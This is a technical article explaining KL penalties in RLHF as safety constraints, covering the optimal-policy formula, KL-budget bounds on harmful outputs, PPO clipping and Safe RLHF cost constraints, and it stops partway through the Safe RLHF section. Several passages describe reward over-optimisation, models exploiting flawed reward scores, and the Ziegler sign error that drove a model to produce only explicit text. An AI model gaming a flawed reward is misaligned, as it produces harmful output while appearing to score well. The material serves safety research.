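# KL penalties as safety constraints in fine-tuned language models

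## The training objective and its three parts: reward, reference model and KL penalty

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the objective as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a second, fixed model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Developers use the penalty during fine-tuning, when they train an existing model further towards a narrower goal such as following instructions. The penalty matters for safety because the fixed model may already behave acceptably, for instance by refusing dangerous requests, and the penalty lowers the objective if the model being trained loses that behaviour. A large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can still outweigh the penalty. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026),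 most systems that train on human preferences still used such a penalty in 2026, though Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for reasoning models and agents now leave it out.

### Policies, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. This makes the model a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces $y$ given $x$.

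In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations of good responses, and training raises the probability of those responses. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the demonstrated tokens. Demonstrations are expensive, and for many qualities people can more easily say which of two answers is better than write the ideal one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the classic procedure. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives each response to a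 prompt a single score. The difference between two responses' scores estimates the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. Finally, the language model generated responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made higher-scoring responses more likely.

Training maximises the reward model's output, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the designers want. The two can differ, especially on text unlike anything the labellers ranked.

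### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over responses drawn from $P$, of the log ratio of each response's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat. A response that $P$ makes $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable as $Q$ does has a log ratio of one nat.

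Take a single harmful prompt and suppose that only two things can happen: the model refuses or it complies. The old model refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the new model refuses 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.99} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.01} \approx 0.144 \text{ nats},$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.99 \ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.9} + 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.1} \approx 0.071 \text{ nats}.$$

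Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence by a factor of two in this case, so it is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it "KL distance".

The reverse KL takes the new model as its first argument and the old model as its second. A developer estimates it by sampling responses from the new model and comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to them. The forward KL swaps the arguments, so its samples come from the old model.

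Reverse and forward KL react to different changes. Suppose the old model adds a safety warning to 10% of its answers on some topic and the new model never does. The reverse KL is only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$ nats, because the new model's own samples contain no warnings and the missing ones have little effect. The forward KL is infinite, because the old model's samples include answers that the new model can never produce. If the new model instead did something that the old one never did, the reverse KL would be the infinite one. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice these infinities become large numbers. More generally, Lambert says that reverse KL applies a large penalty where the new model puts substantial probability on text to which the old model gave low probability, while forward KL penalises failure to cover what the old model did often.

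KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a figure in nats means little without the length of the text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a GPT-2 model to continue passages from books in a cheerful style and let its KL divergence from the starting model reach 10 nats. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this is about 0.4 nats per token.

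### The standard objective

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is the average proxy reward $r$ of the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed model that is usually the one training started from. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The divergence is the reverse KL, so the responses that the policy generates for scoring also serve to estimate the penalty. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same objective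 and its exact solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

An equivalent way to write the objective gives every response an adjusted reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This shows that $\beta$ is measured in reward per nat. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a variance of one on the reference model's samples, and set $\beta$ to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. With those settings, a response that is ten times as probable under the new model as under the reference model loses 0.23 of reward, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so $\beta$ alone is a poor measure of how tightly a training run held its model to the reference.

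If the proxy reward scores a compliant answer to the earlier harmful prompt one point above a refusal, raising compliance from 1% to 10% adds 0.09 to the average reward and 0.144 nats to the divergence. This raises the objective at $\beta = 0.1$, where the penalty is 0.014, but lowers it at $\beta = 1$, where the penalty is 0.144. A smaller increase from 1% to 2% still raises the objective at $\beta = 1$, because it adds 0.010 of reward and 0.004 of penalty.

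Supervised fine-tuning has its own version. There is no reward, so the cross-entropy on the new task takes its place, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses this form to preserve a model's safety behaviour while the model learns tasks such as sentiment classification and school mathematics. Its KL term weights tokens differently and pulls the model towards a reference distribution calibrated for safety, with a coefficient of 3. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the forward KL from a frozen copy of the aligned model, measured on a separate set of alignment prompts. The paper argues that this is better than simply training on refusals, because a refusal supplies only its few target tokens, while the frozen model supplies a probability for every possible token at every position.

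That separate set of prompts addresses a gap in the standard objective, which averages the penalty over $D$. If $D$ contains only articles to summarise, the penalty compares the two models only on summaries, and no term in the objective directly covers how the new model responds to a request for weapon instructions.

### Where safety can enter

Safety can enter the objective through the reward. If labellers mark down harmful compliance, the reward model learns to do the same, and training then pushes compliance below the reference model's 1%. Whether labellers do this depends on their instructions. While collecting training data, including the reward model's, the InstructGPT developers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

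The reference policy also affects safety. A model identical to its reference incurs no penalty at any value of $\beta$, so if the reference complies with 10% of harmful requests, the trained model can do the same without penalty. Increasing $\beta$ without limit reproduces the reference, including its faults. Lambert writes that developers most often use the instruction-tuned model as the reference, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A raw pretrained model would also be mathematically valid, but it would be a much worse choice for preserving refusals because it never had them.

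The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much proxy reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference model, but it applies to every departure alike.

The KL term is computed only from the probabilities that the new model and the reference model assign to outputs, so it doesn't measure whether those outputs are harmful. If we swap the labels in the two-outcome example, so that the old model complies 99% of the time and the new one 90%, the reverse KL is still 0.144 nats. The new model is now safer than the old one, but it receives the same penalty as when it had become more dangerous. The penalty can therefore protect only what the reference model already does, and where the reference behaves badly, the penalty discourages correcting it.

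A coding error by Ziegler and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can keep text fluent, as intended, without keeping its content acceptable. The error flipped the sign of the reward, which would ordinarily have produced incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore rewarded negative sentiment while still holding the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They described the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish.

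### The limit on each update in PPO

The reinforcement learning algorithm in much of this work is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and it has a closeness limit of its own that people easily confuse with the KL penalty. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, where there was no pretrained model to preserve. The algorithm collects a batch of actions from the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on that batch. Too many steps on stale data can wreck the policy, so PPO looks at the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action and removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow interval, typically 0.8 to 1.2. An alternative version adds a KL penalty between the old and new policies, and doubles or halves its coefficient to keep each update near a target size. (The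 paper calls this coefficient β too, but it is a different quantity from the β above.)

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample exactly reproduces the gradient of the clipped version of PPO.

Both versions compare the new policy with the policy just before the update. The comparison point therefore moves with each update, and small permitted steps can add up to a large drift. Suppose compliance with the harmful prompt starts at 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 at each update, which is always inside the interval. After twenty updates it is 38%. A penalty towards the fixed starting model would by then measure a divergence of 1.1 nats, even though no update exceeded PPO's own limit.

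Many RLHF systems use both PPO's clipping and a KL penalty towards the reference model, which Lambert calls double regularisation. He adds that language model training often takes only one gradient step per batch. The policy then has no chance to move away from the one that produced the batch, so clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint. Practice varies, however. Tülu 3 used four update iterations per batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and one for its 405-billion-parameter model.

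### Origins of the penalty

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on existing melodies, froze one copy as the prior policy, and trained another copy with rewards for obeying rules of music theory. They did the same with strings that encode drug-like molecules. Earlier projects had also used reinforcement learning to improve pretrained sequence models, but the new training overwrote what the models had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve that learning because they thought hand-written rewards were too incomplete to trust alone. They did not fully trust the data either, and pointed out that text corpora contain biases. An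 older algorithm they built on used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, much as PPO does, but they used the fixed pretrained model instead.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a transformer language model and to rewards learned from people. They used it to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Samples from a model trained without it are ungrammatical strings of cheerful words.

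In 2020, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, described a penalty that keeps the policy near its supervised starting point. The paper explains that the penalty was needed because the reward model had been trained on a small number of comparisons of one kind of summary. The researchers varied the KL coefficient to see how hard they could optimise before the reward model's scores became useless, and found that past some point further optimisation made the summaries worse. This is over-optimisation, in which a further gain in proxy reward lowers the true reward. Two years later, InstructGPT's developers said they used the penalty to limit over-optimisation, and they applied it at every token relative to the supervised model. They also tried mixing pretraining data into the objective to recover performance lost on public benchmarks.

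These four projects used the penalty to keep text coherent and to stop a model from exploiting a flawed score, not to prevent harmful output. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* instead use it to preserve refusals, with a reference model that already refuses harmful requests.

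## How the penalty changes the probability of unsafe outputs: the mathematics

A short formula gives the exact policy that maximizes the standard objective for any reward, reference policy and KL coefficient. It can be used to calculate how probable a harmful answer becomes when the reward for it is mistakenly high, and what reward is needed to remove a harmful behaviour that the reference policy already has. A separate inequality limits how probable harmful outputs can become at a given KL divergence from the reference policy, and it applies to every policy, not only the optimal one.

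### The policy that maximises the objective

An unrestricted policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently, so solving the problem for one prompt solves it for all of them. With the prompt left out of the notation, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

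$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The values in the denominator don't generally add up to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Replacing the denominator by $Z\pi^*(y)$ gives

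$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximises it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result this way. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, and uses strict concavity to rule out a second maximum.

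The derivation needs a positive $\beta$ and a finite $Z$. According to Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, $Z$ is always finite if the number of possible responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. It can be infinite for heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme scores are too common. Physicists have long known $\pi^*$ as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of the formula in the 2000s. In Dymetman's account, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

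### The odds of a harmful answer

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. It cancels, however, when one divides the probability of one response by that of another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

If response $a$ has a reward $\Delta$ higher than response $b$, the odds of $a$ against $b$ are $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times what they were under the reference model. The same holds for two groups of responses if all the responses within each group have the same reward.

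Suppose that the reference model answers a dangerous request harmfully with probability 0.001 and refuses otherwise, and that a flawed reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points above the refusal. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a harmful answer are multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$, rising from about 0.001 to about 0.055, and the probability rises to 5.2%. The table gives the results for other coefficients.

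| KL coefficient β | Odds multiplier | Probability of the harmful answer | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.2% | 0.16 nats |
| 0.3 | 786 | 44% | 2.4 nats |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 nats |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 99.9998% | 6.9 nats |

Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier, so the harmful answer goes from rare to dominant over a narrow range of coefficients. Its probability reaches 50% at $\beta \approx 0.29$. A developer who tested the model at $\beta = 0.5$ and then chose 0.2 to gain some helpfulness would get a model that gives the harmful answer to this prompt more than half the time.

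*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) treats errors in the reward more generally. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error that varies by response. The best policy for the proxy is then the best policy for the true reward, with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$ and the results rescaled. This exponential factor determines how much true reward is lost. If several reward models have independent errors, averaging their scores shrinks the remaining loss in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, but averaging doesn't help with errors that the models share. If every model overrates the harmful answer by 2 points, so does their average, and every figure in the table stays the same.

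Unsafe outputs can become more common even when the reward doesn't favour them over safe ones. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that if two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference model at any value of $\beta$. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 10% of its attempts, and one in twenty of its working solutions has a security hole. Automated tests give all working programs the same reward. With a small $\beta$, the optimal policy solves the task almost every time, and one in twenty working solutions still has the hole. Insecure working code therefore rises from 0.5% of all responses to nearly 5%.

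### The most that a KL budget allows

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes only the ideal policy, but a limit on the KL divergence constrains any policy. Let $B$ be any set of bad responses, such as all those that contain working weapon instructions. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference produces something in $B$, and $q$ the probability that the new policy does. The KL divergence splits exactly into three parts:

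$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \Big[q \ln\tfrac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\tfrac{1-q}{1-p}\Big] + q\,\mathrm{KL}_B + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{not }B}.$$

The bracket is the two-outcome KL divergence, which compares only how often the two policies produce something bad. $\mathrm{KL}_B$ compares their choices among bad responses, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{not }B}$ compares their choices among the rest. Neither can be negative, so

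$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; K,$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, an upper limit on the divergence. The largest $q$ that satisfies this is the highest probability of a bad response that the budget permits.

If a response in $B$ is certain, then $q = 1$ and the left side is $\ln(1/p)$, so the budget permits certainty whenever $p \ge e^{-K}$. With a budget of 10 nats, $e^{-10}$ is about 1 in 22,000, so the new policy can produce with certainty any kind of response that the reference produces more often than that. This bound is tight, because drawing responses from the reference and discarding those outside $B$ gives a policy that always produces responses in $B$ and has a divergence of exactly $\ln(1/p)$.

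For rarer events the budget still sets a limit below certainty, but a loose one:

| KL budget K | Reference probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, write that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. This is reasonable for a KL budget of 0.1 nats but false for a budget of 10 nats. Making the reference safer lowers the limit only slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of $p$, the probability of the bad event under the reference. At 0.1 nats, making the event a million times less likely under the reference lowers the limit only from 3.7% to 0.7%. These figures are worst cases, which a policy approaches only if the reward or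 an accident of training pushes it towards the bad event.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward, illustrates the size of a 10-nat budget. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved under simplifying assumptions that, for long responses, best-of-N with $N = e^K$ behaves almost like the optimal policy with a budget of $K$ nats. A 10-nat budget then corresponds to picking the best of about 22,000 responses. If the reference produces some harmful answer once in 22,000 attempts, that answer will typically appear among the samples, and best-of-N will select it if the reward model overrates it.

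The bound covers whole responses, and 10 nats over a 500-token answer is only 0.02 nats per token. Limiting only the average over prompts is weaker still. If one training prompt in a hundred is dangerous, an average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on each dangerous prompt if the others use none.

The bound also fails if the reference moves with each update, as PPO's comparison point does. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, gives an example with Gaussian policies in which the divergence from the original policy after $n$ equal updates is $n^2$ times that of a single update. A hundred updates of 0.01 nats each therefore produce a divergence of 100 nats from the original policy.

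### Events of probability zero

If the reference gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, since multiplying zero by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives zero. Lowering $\beta$ doesn't change this. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, the policy optimises freely, but only over actions to which the reference gives positive probability.

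A response with zero probability under the reference model would therefore be ruled out completely, but language models give every response at least a tiny probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the optimal policy then gives every action a non-zero probability, and presents this as a guarantee against a loss of variety. The same guarantee applies to harmful responses, so no finite reward with a positive $\beta$ will remove them completely.

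When the reference model imitates a trustworthy person, it may give a small probability to an action that person would never take. Cohen and colleagues use such a case to show that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The fine-tuned policy gives the action the same probability as the reference does, so the divergence between them is zero. The person's divergence from the reference is tiny, but the fine-tuned policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

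### Correcting an unsafe reference

The same formulas apply when the reference is unsafe and the reward is right. Suppose that the reference complies with 60% of harmful requests and the developers want 1%. The smallest KL divergence that permits this is

$$0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.6} + 0.99 \ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.4} \approx 0.86 \text{ nats}.$$

With a KL budget of 0.5 nats on these prompts, no policy could reduce compliance to 1%, whatever its reward. With a KL penalty, reaching 1% means cutting the odds of compliance from 1.5 to about 0.01, a factor of 148, so refusal must score $\beta \ln 148 \approx 5\beta$ higher than compliance. That is 1 point at $\beta = 0.2$ and 2.5 points at $\beta = 0.5$. If refusal scores only 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal policy still complies with 17% of harmful requests.

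The KL divergence needed to change a behaviour's probability depends on the direction of the change. Removing a behaviour of probability $p$ requires $\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$, which is 0.92 nats for 60% compliance and only 0.01 nats for 1%. Making that behaviour certain requires $\ln\frac{1}{p}$, or 4.6 nats if it starts at 1%. When the reference model already refuses nearly everything dangerous, a tight KL limit leaves plenty of scope for removing the remaining failures and much less for increasing them. This is a good reason to make the reference model safe before any further training.

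### When a penalty and a budget are equivalent

With a KL budget, the problem is to maximise the average reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le K$. The usual method turns the constraint into a penalty, whose weight is the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \beta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - K\big).$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the term $\beta K$ is a constant, so the best policy is the $\pi^*$ derived above. We then choose the $\beta$ at which the divergence of $\pi^*$ equals $K$. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the unique solution to the budget problem. In the example with the flawed reward, a budget of 0.16 nats corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$ and a budget of 6.4 nats to $\beta = 0.2$. Any budget above 6.9 nats has no effect in that example because the policy can already give the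 harmful answer every time, so the multiplier $\beta$ is zero.

At the optimum, the multiplier $\beta$ is also the rate at which average reward increases with the budget, so raising the budget from 6.4 to 6.5 nats increases average reward by about 0.02 points.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why the correspondence is exact. The average reward is linear and the KL divergence is convex over the set of all probability distributions, and the reference itself has a KL divergence strictly below any positive budget. Under these conditions, the strong duality theorem guarantees that the penalised and constrained problems have the same best value.

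A neural network can't represent every distribution. It may have no setting of its weights that produces the average of two distributions it can represent, so the set of policies it can reach may not be convex. Suppose that training can reach only three policies: the reference itself, with 0 nats and 0 reward; a cautious policy with 3 nats and a reward of 1; and an aggressive one with 6 nats and a reward of 4. A budget of 3 nats selects the cautious policy, but no penalty coefficient $\beta$ does. The aggressive policy has the highest objective for any $\beta$ below 2/3, and the reference has the highest for any $\beta$ above 2/3, so a developer tuning $\beta$ would see the model jump from one to the other.

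Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove the same failure for a continuous problem, which is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ subject to an upper limit on $\sin x$. The solution is where $\sin x$ equals the limit, but a fixed penalty on $\sin x$ always selects one of the two ends of the interval. In general, fixed weights can reach only the points on a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope. An algorithm can instead adjust the weight during training, raising it while the divergence is above its limit and lowering it while the divergence is below. In Ramirez and colleagues' example, this finds the solution if the adjustment includes enough damping. They object to fixed penalties only for requirements that must be met, not for preferences.

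Even where a KL penalty is exactly equivalent to a constraint, the equivalence holds only with the right coefficient, which nobody knows in advance. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) makes the same point about constraints on a separate safety cost, where optimizing with an arbitrary fixed multiplier need not solve the constrained problem.

### How far trained models are from the optimum

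For any policy $\pi$, the derivation of $\pi^*$ gives the exact shortfall in the objective:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Policies that score almost the same on the training objective can differ greatly in safety. In the flawed-reward example at $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 5.2% of the time. The reference, which gives it 0.1% of the time, and a policy that gives it 13% of the time both score only 0.024 lower. A training run that ends within 0.024 of the maximum could therefore have any harmful-answer rate between 0.1% and 13%, and these outcomes would be barely distinguishable on the training curve.

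Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close real training comes to the ideal. They estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, using only samples from the reference, and compared it with the results of several methods. In their safety task, a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr had to give harmless answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. Best-of-N stayed close to the ideal curve throughout, though at the highest divergences it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt. Three training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well below the curve at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Models trained with these three methods had moved further from the reference than their reward required. The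 bad-event bound still holds for them, but the odds formula doesn't predict their behaviour exactly.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain why rare harmful outputs are hard to eliminate through training. Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it, so as the model improves and produces fewer bad responses, it gets fewer corrections. To show this, they trained a small model, DistilGPT2, to continue "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of offensive continuations exactly. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their own method, which trains a second model to find low-reward responses so that the first can learn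 to avoid them, made the probability much lower at nearly the same average reward.

An ordinary training run may leave much of a failure's 0.1% probability in place, even though removing it would add almost nothing to the KL divergence and $\pi^*$ makes the failure rarer whenever it lowers the reward.

### The objective as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update. In Bayesian inference, one multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior distribution. Here the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi^*$ is the reference policy conditioned on the text being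 inoffensive. Training a network to maximise the objective is then variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent. Closeness in this search means low divergence from $\pi^*$, not from the reference policy as in the penalty.

Korbak and colleagues argue that without the KL term the objective is wrong for a language model. The policy that maximises average reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it happens even with an accurate reward and good exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that always wrote the same best text. Korbak and colleagues add that a method that minimises KL divergence to a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets comparable results, and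 conclude that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term, not because it maximises reward.

Later work makes the KL penalty look like a weaker remedy for collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, but argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ can itself be collapsed. At KL coefficients such as 0.001, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability, and almost all the probability goes to a single solution. Even a perfect training algorithm would then produce a model with little variety.

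Preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent harm, as the sign error by Ziegler and colleagues showed. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy in the flawed-reward example gives a harmful answer 96% of the time. If all the harmful answers have the same reward, the policy's harmful answers are exactly as fluent and varied as the reference model's. Conversely, a model that gave the same refusal to every dangerous request would be safe despite having fully collapsed on those requests.

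The Bayesian reading doesn't make the reward trustworthy either. The 96% is a correct posterior given that prior and that evidence, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels behind the evidence are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another on about 72% of comparisons. The Bayesian reading also doesn't determine how much weight the evidence deserves. Since $e^{r/0.2} = (e^r)^5$, choosing $\beta = 0.2$ treats one reward score as five independent pieces of evidence that all agree. Setting $\beta = 1$ would count the same flawed score once and raise the harmful answer's probability only to 0.7%. Korbak and colleagues say that their perspective offers little guidance on such choices.

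The Bayesian view of KL-penalised training helps separate two ways in which training can fail. The posterior may be the wrong target because the reward or the reference model is bad, or the network may approximate the right target poorly. Better optimisation helps only with the second problem. For example, if the target gives a harmful answer 96% of the time, a better optimiser brings the model's rate closer to 96%.

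## Stating a safety limit as a separate constraint

β applies to every departure from the reference model, whether harmful or not. Designers who want to restrict harmful departures in particular therefore add a separate score of how harmful a response is, called a safety cost, and set a limit on it.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty, so the objective becomes the average of $r - \lambda c$ minus the KL term, where $c$ is the cost. The earlier derivation still applies with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$:

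$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta}.$$

The flawed reward model scored a harmful answer 2 points above a refusal, which raised the answer's probability from 0.1% to 5.2% at β = 0.5. Doubling β lowers that probability to 0.7%, but it also halves the effect of every legitimate difference in reward on the log odds. If β stays at 0.5 and a separate cost model scores the harmful answer 1 point above the refusal, setting λ = 2 cancels the mistaken reward and returns the probability to 0.1%. Setting λ = 4 lowers it to 0.002%. Preferences among answers of equal cost stay as strong as before. This method works only if the cost model assigns the harmful answer a higher cost than the refusal.

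### Safe RLHF

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats helpfulness and harmlessness separately because ordinary RLHF can overemphasise helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. The approach goes back to *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which separated the two from the labelling stage onwards. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as harmful or harmless by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall ranking.

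Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Their ideal was a cost of at most zero for every response the model could produce. No model could meet that limit exactly, since no response has zero probability, so they limited the average instead:

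$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

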